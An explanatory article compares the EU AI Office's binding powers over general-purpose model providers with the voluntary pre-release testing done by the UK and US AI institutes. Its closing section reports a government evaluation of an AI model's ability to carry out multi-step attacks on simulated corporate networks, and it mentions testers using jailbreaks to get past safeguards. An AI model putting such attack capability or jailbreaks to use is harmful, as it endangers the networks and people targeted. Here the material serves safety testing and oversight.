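# The EU AI Office compared with the UK and US AI safety institutes

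## What the AI Office and the safety institutes are

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union, that supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants. Its authority comes from the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in force since 1 August 2024. In the autumn of 2023, the United Kingdom and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a technical body that studies and tests advanced AI models and advises on them. Neither government gave its institute any power over the companies that build those models. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the American one is called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

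All three deal with the same few developers and study many of the same dangers. The difference between them matters most when a developer refuses to cooperate.

### How the three bodies began

The UK institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government research team that ministers had announced in April 2023 and backed with £100 million. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the taskforce's permanent successor on 26 October 2023 (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). The institute launched on 2 November, the last day of the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. In the UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, ministers promised that it would test frontier models, the most advanced ones, before and after release. They also announced a partnership with the US institute, which had launched the day before.

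The parent ministry is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Donelan headed at the time. Under the founding paper, the UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute took over the Taskforce's safety research and testing. The Taskforce's other jobs, finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening British AI capabilities, stayed with policy teams in the same ministry.

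The U.S. Department of Commerce announced the American institute on 1 November 2023, according to the date on WKGC's reprint of the press release, *US establishes AI Safety Institute to lead efforts on trustworthy AI* (2023). The department placed the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), its agency for measurement and technical standards (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023). The institute was to support the tasks that President Biden had given the department in an executive order earlier that week. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was at Bletchley with Vice President Kamala Harris at the time. The institute got its leadership only in February 2024, according to *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a brief from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels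 think tank.

The Commission acted later and used a formal legal act. The EU's legislators had reached a political agreement on the AI Act on 8 December 2023, and the Commission wanted preparations to start before they adopted the final text. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), which took effect on 21 February, created the Office inside the Commission's digital department, the Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT). The decision provided no new money. Officials were to come from existing DG CONNECT posts, and the Digital Europe Programme, an existing EU fund, was to cover outside staff and operations.

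On 29 May 2024 the Commission announced the Office's units and its head, Lucilla Sioli, previously the Commission's director for AI and digital industry. *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge* (Kroet, 2024) described the Office as a restructuring of an existing Commission unit. The new structure took effect on 16 June.

Legally, the AI Office is hardly separate from the European Commission. *Article 3* of the AI Act defines it as a "function" of the Commission and adds that any reference to the AI Office means the Commission. The Office's staff can investigate a company and draft a decision, but the Commission makes the final decision.

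### General-purpose models, providers and systemic risk

Three terms in the AI Act determine which models and which companies the AI Office supervises.

A *general-purpose AI model* is a model that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many products. The European Commission's FAQ on the Act gives a large generative model that produces text, images, audio or video as the typical example. Under the Act, a model is a component that becomes an AI system when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. GPT-4 is a model, and a chatbot that runs on it is a system. The definition excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A model that has never left the laboratory therefore does not clearly fit the definition, although safety institutes often want to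 examine models at that stage.

A *provider* is the person, company or public body that develops a model, or commissions one, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether paid or free. OpenAI, the American company that built GPT-4 and sells access to it in Europe, is a provider. A Munich software firm that builds a legal assistant on GPT-4 is a "downstream provider" under the Act, and OpenAI generally keeps the duties that apply to the model itself.

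*Systemic risk* is a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of products that use the model. For example, if a model can write working attacks on hospital networks, every product that contains it may be able to do the same. Providers of models with systemic risk have extra duties, including testing the models, reducing the risks and reporting serious incidents.

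The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out two ways for a model to be classified as having systemic risk. It may have "high-impact capabilities", which evaluators establish with technical tools and benchmarks. Or the Commission may decide that the model is equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, the independent experts who advise the AI Office. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are elementary calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. A computer performing 10^18 of these every second would take about 116 days to reach that threshold. *European Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership*, a note by the law firm Soulier Avocats, gives GPT-4 as an example of a model that might pose systemic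 risk.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. That standard rises whenever a stronger model appears, but the 10^25 threshold stays the same until the Commission changes it. Over time, the presumption based on that threshold can cover models well behind the frontier. It can also miss a model that reaches the frontier with less computation. The Commission can use its power to designate models by decision in such cases.

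Recital 111 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reprints, calls the number an initial threshold that should be adjusted to reflect improvements in algorithms and hardware. Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend it when necessary. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), Commission guidelines of July 2025 also allow a provider to contest the presumption by arguing from a model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, even though it passed the threshold.

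### Regulator or safety institute

Public bodies for AI have a confusing range of names, and four questions sort them more reliably than the names do:

- Can the body compel a company to hand over documents or a model?
- Can it punish a company that refuses?
- Who pays for it and directs it?
- What does it produce?

A regulator has legal powers to compel and punish companies, which a safety institute lacks. A regulator's most important products are binding decisions, while a safety institute works with whatever developers agree to give it and produces test results, research, tools and advice. Who funds and directs a body distinguishes the two kinds less clearly, since governments fund both, but it affects how easily someone can change the body's purpose.

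Kore and Dhawan's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* defines an institute as a state-backed body that evaluates AI systems, conducts safety research and passes information between government, industry and academia, but has no direct regulatory power. The UK government said in 2023 that its institute was "not a regulator", would have no responsibility for release decisions, and would not declare any system "safe".

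| | AI Office | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Decision of 24 January 2024; units from 16 June 2024 | 2 November 2023 | Announced 1 November 2023 |
| Can it compel? | Yes, through the Commission, which can demand information, examine models and order changes | No; developers give access by agreement | No; developers sign voluntary agreements |
| Can it punish? | Yes, through Commission fines | No | No |
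| Who pays and directs? | European Commission (DG CONNECT), from EU programme money | DSIT, from the UK science budget | Department of Commerce, through NIST, with yearly funds that depend on Congress |
| What does it produce? | Investigations, draft decisions, guidelines, codes of practice, model evaluations, research funding | Model evaluations, safety research, exchange of information | Model evaluations, guidelines, support for voluntary standards |

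The budgets are harder to compare. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations put them at £100 million for the UK, $10 million for the US institute in 2024–25, and €46.5 million to set up the AI Office. But the British figure was the original investment in the Taskforce. The think tank's description of the funding as "secured until 2030" is slightly overstated, because the founding paper promised to repeat the 2024–25 budget every year until the end of the decade only if the institute could show it still needed the money. The American figure covers one year, and the European money came from existing budgets and paid for an office with many tasks besides safety.

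Because of those other tasks, some lists classify the AI Office as a safety institute and others as a regulator. Kore and Dhawan include it among the bodies that do an institute's work under another name. Their own definition seems to exclude it, though they allow that regulatory power "varies by jurisdiction". The OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026) classifies it as a governance body and counts research on AI safety as one of its four main functions. The Centre for Future Generations included the Office in a table of institutes, but wrote later in the same brief that it "is not an AI Safety Institute".

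Its reasons were that the Office alone had regulatory powers, had the widest remit of the bodies in the group, and had grown out of an existing department. By its account, the Commission gave the Office an institute's duties later, when governments announced a network of institutes and the EU needed a member. The think tank doubted that companies would trust a body that might later penalise them, and suggested leaving risk assessment to a new scientific institution, perhaps modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. It wrote this in the Office's first months, when important posts were still empty, so its complaints about a slow start may not describe the Office today. Its point about mixed duties is stronger, because the founding decision gives the Office the job of both enforcing the AI Act and supporting "the accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI,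 with Europe's competitiveness and growth in view.

The AI Office's units combine regulation and safety work with support for developing and using AI. The European Commission's *Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership* lists five units. Two of them, Regulation and Compliance and AI Safety, deal with rules and dangers. The Excellence in AI and Robotics unit funds research and development, another unit works on uses such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis, and the last encourages businesses to take up AI. By May 2026, there was a sixth unit, for health and life science, according to the Commission's *European AI Office*.

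An official who wants European firms to adopt AI faster has some reason to go easy on the companies that supply it. The UK and US have a similar conflict at the level of the minister, because DSIT and the Department of Commerce also promote their national industries. Kore and Dhawan see an advantage in the European arrangement because it directly links the people who evaluate models with the people who enforce the law. By the first two questions, the AI Office is a regulator, and its AI Safety unit is the part that resembles an institute.

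### What the new names changed

The UK and US governments founded their institutes without legislation, and in 2025 both rewrote their institutes' missions, also without legislation. The AI Office's supervisory tasks are harder to change because the AI Act sets them, and only the EU's legislators can amend the Act, apart from certain details such as the compute threshold.

In February 2025, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle turned the UK's AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute, a change he called "the logical next step" at the Munich Security Conference. The institute's original mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". Under that mission, the government listed four areas for early testing: the help AI could give malicious actors, harm to society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of human control. Harm to society included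 biased outputs, discrimination, privacy and psychological effects.

Kore and Dhawan describe the institute's new focus as serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. This focus explicitly excludes bias and freedom of speech. Relying on press coverage, they also report that "societal impacts" became "societal resilience" in the institute's public materials and that references to unequal outcomes were removed.

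Critics at the think tank Demos and the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that a range of harms to people would now go unexamined, which follows from the stated exclusions. Kore and Dhawan go further and conclude that the new remit leaves no room for long-term dangers. That is harder to support, because the institute's aim, as quoted in Wikipedia's *AI Security Institute*, is "to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", which is broad enough to include loss of control. Ministers did not change the institute's parent ministry or give it legal powers.

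The American institute's mission changed more. The 2023 institute was to lead the government's work on "AI safety and trust", help develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and give researchers places to study emerging risks. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed in the name of national security. CAISI would be industry's main point of contact in the government for testing, make voluntary agreements with developers, and concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

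CAISI has two tasks that were not in the 2023 announcement. It is to assess the AI systems of rival states, including possible hidden backdoors, and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The statement names no foreign law, but the AI Act is an obvious candidate because it puts duties on American providers. Part of CAISI's mission may therefore be to resist the rules that the AI Office enforces.

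Commentators disagreed about how much this mattered. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented it as a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a move away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. CAISI remained in NIST and continued to evaluate advanced models by agreement with their developers, which supports MacKenzie's reading. However, its reasons for doing that work and the risks it focused on changed in the direction Carvao described.

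About a year later NIST also removed "safety" from the name of the AI Safety Consortium, a forum of some 280 companies, universities and other organisations that it had set up alongside the institute. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* lists the renamed body's six task groups. One works on the bias and limitations of generative tools, a subject the UK had by then dropped from its institute's remit.

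## The AI Office's legal powers over model providers

The AI Office can compel and punish companies under Articles 88 to 94 of the AI Act, which cover the supervision of general-purpose models, and Article 101, which covers fines. The Commission filled in much of the procedure less than two weeks before these powers took effect, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out, among other things, how deeply the Commission can examine a model.

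### Who holds the powers

National authorities and the Commission share enforcement of the AI Act, an arrangement that *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes as hybrid. For general-purpose models, *Article 88* of the original text, reprinted on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the Commission "exclusive powers" to supervise and enforce providers' duties and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. A national authority that wants action on a model has to ask the Commission to take it.

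The Commission's duty to use the Office applies "without prejudice to the powers of organisation of the Commission" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 88*), so the Commission can restructure the Office without asking the legislators. Article 64, the Act's general article on the Office, does not separate it from the Commission either, since it requires the Commission to develop the EU's expertise in AI through the Office.

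The commissioners, or someone acting on their authority, would have to adopt any fine on OpenAI, because the Office's head could not do so independently. Commissioners are politicians who also run the EU's trade policy, including with the United States, where most of the largest providers are headquartered. Officials who find a clear infringement therefore cannot be sure that a decision will follow. But no single national government can stall a case. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, contrasts this with the EU's data protection law, which 27 national authorities have enforced slowly and unevenly.

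### What can start a case

The AI Office needs no particular reason to monitor a provider. Under Article 89, monitoring includes checking whether providers keep to an approved code of practice. The article also gives downstream providers a right to complain. A complaint must name a contact at the model provider, describe the facts, and explain which rules the downstream provider believes the model provider has broken and why.

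If OpenAI withheld technical information that the Munich firm with a GPT-4 legal assistant was entitled to, the firm could complain to the European Commission. It could use the form in the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), in any official EU language. The firm would have to identify itself to the Commission, which promises confidential treatment. Complaining about a main supplier is still risky, because a provider facing a fine can ask to see the documents behind the accusation, with business secrets and other confidential information blacked out. The Commission does not have to open a case. If it opens one after a complaint and then wants to drop it, it must first let the complainant comment.

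The Scientific Panel can also prompt a case by sending a qualified alert under the Act. Article 90 (European Commission) allows this when the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for classification as a systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission then informs the AI Board, which represents the member states, and may use any of its powers to look into the matter. The Commission can choose whether to act, even though Recital 163 (Mishcon de Reya) states that alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", because a recital only explains a law and Article 90 is binding.

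This route opened fairly late. ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) reported that the panel's 60 experts were appointed to two-year terms on 2 June 2026, two months before the enforcement powers began.

### Requests for information

The request for information is the easiest power for the European Commission to use, because it requires no suspicion of wrongdoing. Under *Article 91* of the Act, the Commission can demand the documents that a provider is obliged to keep, plus any other information it needs to assess compliance. According to National Law Review, every provider must keep technical documentation, inform downstream firms, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Extra duties for models with systemic risk include testing, incident reporting and cybersecurity.

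The panel can ask the Commission to send a request on its behalf, with reasons, when it needs the information for its own tasks.

A provider must supply the information the Commission requests. Its lawyers may answer for it, but the provider remains responsible if the answer is wrong, incomplete or misleading. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and the possible fines, specify the information required and set a deadline. The Act sets no minimum deadline. Under the procedural regulation, a provider can ask for an extension before the deadline passes, and the Commission considers whether granting it would harm the investigation. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, the first formal requests date from 29 August 2026, less than four weeks after the power began.

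### Examining a model

The Commission needs access to a model to find out how it behaves, because documents show only what the company has recorded. Article 92 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model, after consulting the AI Board, in two situations. The first is when the information it requested was not enough to assess compliance. The second is when it wants to investigate systemic risks in one of the most capable models, in particular after an alert from the panel.

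The article mentions access through an API, the interface that lets outside software send queries to a model, and through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That could have meant little more than the access any paying customer has. The procedural regulation goes much further. The Commission can ask for:

- the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behaviour;
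- the computer infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while the model is running;
- every level of access that the provider gives its own employees.

The difference in access matters for safety testing because developers often put filters around a model to block dangerous requests. A tester outside the company may only learn that the filters work. Someone with an employee's access may be able to switch them off and measure what the model can do without them.

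The Commission can also set minimum technical requirements, such as response speed, and the provider may not impose constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". It can make the provider turn off logging of the evaluators' activity to the extent needed to protect the test's confidentiality and integrity, because a company that could read the questions might learn what the regulator was looking for.

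These formal powers are strong, and they come with detailed safeguards. To obtain access, the Commission must adopt a decision that specifies the means of access, the components, the conditions and the time limit. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so a question about a copyright policy would hardly justify a demand for the model's weights. If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must check their ownership, management and staff links to providers, and their contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. The experts must commit to confidentiality and security rules. Providers can object to an expert, but the Commission may end the appointment on that ground only if the objection proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert fails the criteria.

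The independence test may be awkward to apply. Christoph notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, and anyone with recent experience of such models may well have gained it under contract to a developer. The regulation requires the Commission to take such contracts into account but does not automatically disqualify evaluators who have had them.

### Dialogue and binding commitments

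The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with a provider before demanding information, access or changes. Before requesting access, it can use the dialogue to ask about internal testing, safeguards and other measures against systemic risk. The Office does not have to hold a dialogue, even if the provider asks for one.

Officials also talk to providers less formally. In the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a set of answers for companies, the Office calls "technical compliance dialogues" its "first tool of choice". It had held these dialogues for a year before it could compel providers to act, and it expected to continue or intensify them afterwards. It would use its formal powers where the dialogues were not sufficient.

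If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk during a structured dialogue, the Commission may make them binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. For example, if an evaluation found that a model could help an amateur attack a power grid, the provider might offer to restrict the relevant functions to vetted customers and retest every new version. The Commission could then make those commitments binding and close the matter.

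Christoph compares this to EU competition law, in which companies can offer remedies without a formal finding that they broke the law. This spares both sides years of litigation, but because the Commission establishes no infringement, other companies learn less about where the limits are. He also worries that if the Office accepted vague assurances, providers would conclude that it was unwilling to confront them.

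The Commission can reopen a case if the provider breaks its commitments, if the earlier decision depended on incomplete or misleading information, or if the model's risks change significantly. Fining a provider for a broken commitment may be harder, because Article 101 does not list it as a ground. The Commission would probably have to show a breach of the Act itself or of a measure it had ordered.

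### Orders to change or withdraw a model

The European Commission's *Article 93* covers the strongest measures. The Commission "may request" them, but a provider that ignores the request faces a fine, so in substance it is an order. It can require a provider to do one of three things, where "necessary and appropriate":

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the duties of all model providers and the rules on EU representatives for foreign ones;
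- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has produced "serious and substantiated concern" about it;
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

The conditions differ by measure. The first item does not mention Article 55, which sets out the extra duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission must apparently carry out an evaluation before it can make a provider reduce such a risk, but the text attaches no such condition to withdrawal, the harshest measure. A court would probably still expect strong evidence for withdrawal, because EU law requires the Commission to act proportionately.

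The articles do not require the Commission to use its powers over information, evaluation and measures in a fixed order. It can start an evaluation of systemic risk without first requesting information, and it can order a provider to publish a missing training summary without first examining the model. Christoph describes the powers as "designed to escalate in sequence", which is a fair account of how a cautious regulator would use them.

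Under the procedural regulation, the Commission may order interim measures before it opens proceedings for a fine if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a *prima facie* finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight.

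Articles 88 to 94 of the AI Act do not give the Commission the power to issue interim orders. The Commission created that power in a regulation whose legal basis is the authority to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines. A provider that lost access to the European market through an interim order could argue that the Commission had given itself a power the legislators had not granted. The counter-argument is that the Commission can already restrict a model under Article 93, and an interim order only lets it do so sooner. No court had settled the point when the regulation took effect in August 2026.

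*Article 94* gives providers some protection against all these measures by applying the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. An authority must state its exact grounds, tell the company what remedies it has, and normally give it at least ten working days to respond before acting. In urgent cases the authority may act first and hear the company afterwards.

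### Fines

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently:

- infringes the relevant provisions of the Act;
- fails to comply with a request for documents or information, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- fails to comply with a measure under Article 93;
- fails to give access to a model for an evaluation.

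For each of the four, the maximum fine is 3% of the provider's total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For providers with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of its turnover. Above €500 million, the maximum rises with turnover. Christoph calculates that it would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

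He also claims that a lower ceiling, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, applies to providers that refuse information or access, but this conflicts with Article 101. His figures appear in Article 99, which covers fines in connection with AI systems. According to Mondaq, they apply there to companies that give incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to national authorities or to the bodies that certify products. The table shows that the difference is large, assuming the higher figure would also apply under his version.

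| Worldwide annual turnover | Ceiling under Article 101 | Ceiling for refusal on Christoph's account |
|---|---|---|
| €50 million | €15 million | €7.5 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €7.5 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €200 million |

The maximum fine for refusing access is the same as for a serious infringement. If it were a third as high, a company with something to hide could save money by refusing. The Commission still decides the amount in each case. It must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, keep the fine proportionate, and take account of any commitments the provider has made, including those in a code of practice.

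Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes, and can ask to see the Commission's file. Outside lawyers and technical experts, whom the provider names in advance, may see confidential documents that the provider's own employees may not. The Commission generally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Requests for information or access, invitations to a structured dialogue and the opening of proceedings each restart this five-year period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time in court.

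The provider can then appeal to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The fine is the only sanction that Article 101 clearly provides. The article also refers to the Commission setting "periodic penalty payments", which build up for each day a company fails to comply, but it gives no rate for them and no rule on when the Commission may impose them. A wealthy provider that paid a fine and kept withholding its model might therefore feel less pressure than the headline figure suggests, unless the Commission fined it again or restricted the model.

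### The timetable

Providers have had to comply with their duties since 2 August 2025 for models they placed on the market on or after that date. The Commission could use its powers to enforce those duties from 2 August 2026. For models already on the market before August 2025, providers generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is one of those older models. The extra time probably matters little for the most capable models, because leading developers replace them often, but it matters more for older models that many products still use.

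In the year between the start of providers' duties and the start of its enforcement powers, the AI Office received information from providers and discussed with them how they handled systemic risks. It could not fine a company that declined to cooperate, so its position towards developers was close to that of a safety institute.

### What the Digital Omnibus added

The amending law of July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is called the Digital Omnibus on AI and is best known for postponing the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring, to December 2027 and August 2028. It also made the AI Office responsible for many more products, but it did not change the dates for general-purpose models or the articles on the Commission's powers over their providers.

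Since 2 August 2026 the Office has had exclusive authority over two kinds of AI systems. The first is systems whose provider, or another company in the same corporate group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. ChatGPT is an example, because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and its models. The Munich firm's legal assistant remains under national supervision because a different company made the model. The second is AI systems that are, or are part of, the very large online platforms and search engines that the EU regulates under its Digital Services Act.

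Within the first group, national authorities remain responsible for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, and for AI in critical infrastructure and the courts. They are also responsible for certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide.

For these products the Office has powers that it lacks over models. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with help from the national police if the company obstructs them. National law may require a judge's authorisation. The Office can also order a company to preserve data and impose daily penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover, or about €2.7 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion.

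The rules for systems are milder than those for models in one respect. The Office can send a company a "simple" request for information about a system, which the company need not answer, although it may face a fine if it answers with incorrect or misleading information. The Office must issue a decision to oblige the company to reply. Article 91 does not provide for voluntary requests about models.

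An inspection at OpenAI's European offices would therefore have to concern a product such as ChatGPT. The law limits the use of material collected by inspectors to the purposes of the AI Act, which also contains the rules on models. Evidence from a product inspection could perhaps support a case about the model, though the provider would probably contest this.

The legislators added a paragraph to Article 64 requiring "adequate resources" for the Office's enforcement tasks. The requirement applies "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the amount of funding still depends on the EU's ordinary budget negotiations.

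### What happens before release

The AI Act does not require a provider to obtain a licence before it releases a general-purpose model, whereas a new medicine needs approval before it can be sold in the EU. The provider decides when the model is ready, and the Commission can examine it afterwards. The Omnibus introduced limited advance checks for products by making the Commission responsible for the pre-market assessment of high-risk systems that are under the Office's authority and need approval from an outside body. That rule applies to the system a customer buys, not to the model itself.

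Work before release is also largely exempt. Article 2(6) excludes models that a developer creates and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes any research, testing or development activity on a model before its provider places it on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Recital 97, which *Deep dive into the AI Act* (2024) quotes, repeats that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes research models and prototypes. It would also exempt a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

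Once the provider places the model on the market, the exemption ends and the Act applies, wherever the provider is based. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a provider that builds its model into its own product and offers the product in the EU has also placed the model on the market.

If a developer finishes training a powerful model in March, tests it until June and releases it in Europe in July, the Commission can demand documents, access and changes from July onward. It would struggle to compel an examination between March and June, when a dangerous capability would be easiest to contain.

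Even before release, a provider must notify the Commission when it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models. The Office should therefore learn about the model during development, and officials can then ask the provider to agree to a dialogue. The interim measures might allow the Commission to block a release, but it would need evidence of an infringement, and few of the Act's duties apply to a model that is not yet on the market. The clearest example of an infringement at that stage would be failure to notify the Commission.

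Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported the day after the powers took effect that the Commission could evaluate models before release. The legal text does not support reading this as a general power to compel such evaluations, although the exact reach of the exemption was in dispute later in 2026. The Commission would ordinarily need the developer's consent to evaluate a model before release, as the British and American institutes do.

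## How the UK and US institutes test models without legal powers

UK AISI and CAISI can examine an unreleased model only if its developer gives them access. Both have still tested some of the most capable models before their public release.

### What a testing agreement covers

By late 2024 the US institute had signed agreements with developers including Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026) outlines the terms, which allow CAISI to evaluate models before release, assess them again afterwards and do research with the companies. Specialists from other government agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified environments, where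 officials may use secret information that a company's own testers cannot see. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased.

The kind of access determines what testers can learn. Through an API they see only a model's inputs and outputs, which is called black-box access. White-box access also lets them examine the model's internals, such as its weights. It also matters whether testers receive the model before or after tuning, the later stage of training in which developers teach it, among other things, to refuse dangerous requests. A tuned model that refuses to write malware may still be able to. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 article on the OECD's AI policy site, welcomed companies' promises of API access but warned that thorough evaluations might need more.

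Developers have since gone further, and NIST reports that they "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. The AI Office can legally demand this kind of access, but CAISI has to ask for it, and the developer decides which models to share and in what condition.

NIST's announcement does not commit CAISI to publishing its results. The stated aims are to share information, encourage "voluntary product improvements" and give officials a clear understanding of what AI can do. UK AISI publishes its results and names the models it tests. Its account of the April 2026 evaluation described below does not explain whether the developer could have objected to the contents. Even if it could not, developers have some indirect influence, because a company embarrassed by an institute may not give it the next model.

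When the institutes find a fault, they can tell the developer and other officials, but they cannot make the developer fix it. In a joint test in 2024, the UK and US institutes found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave "answers that should have been prevented" when testers used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards.

### The test of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, Anthropic had given UK AISI early access, and the institute's task was to find out whether the model was a real step change in cyber capability. The institute was well placed to judge this because it had run the same cyber tests on AI models since 2023.

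The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) covers two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, the capture-the-flag challenge, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". The institute grades these challenges from "technical non-expert" to "expert". No model could complete the expert tasks before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, averaged over five runs of up to 50 million tokens each (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).

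The institute built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones" because capture-the-flag challenges test one skill at a time, whereas an intruder in a company's network has to carry out dozens of steps across several machines. An attack on the simulated network takes 32 steps, from the first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and the institute estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it. The testers told Mythos Preview to attack, gave it network access, and let it use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. It was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

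Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% (95% confidence interval). The average number of steps completed is better evidence because every attempt contributes to it. On average, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

The institute's simulated network had no active defenders and lacked security tools that real companies often have, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms, so real targets would often be harder. But the model was still improving as it neared its token limit, and the institute expected further gains beyond it, so an attacker with more money could probably get more out of the same model. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but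 could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

Mythos Preview also failed to finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence of whether it can attack industrial systems.

UK AISI published the scores, charts comparing the model with earlier ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the limits of the tests. It also advised potential victims to install security updates, control access, configure systems securely and keep comprehensive logs. In keeping with its founding remit, it expressed no view on whether Anthropic should release the model.

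The UK institute could use its results to inform and persuade, but it could not require Anthropic to add a safeguard, limit the number of customers or wait. Under the AI Act, similar results from an AI Office evaluation might amount to the "serious and substantiated concern" that allows the Commission to make a provider reduce a systemic risk, at least once the model was on the EU market.

The institute also could not insist on seeing later versions, which can differ a good deal from the one tested before release. The developer decides whether to share them. In May the AI Security Institute reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview had completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between three and six could be luck, but the newer checkpoint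 had also finished a simulation that the earlier one had failed to complete. The institute said that later versions of the same model can change its estimates of what the best AI can do.

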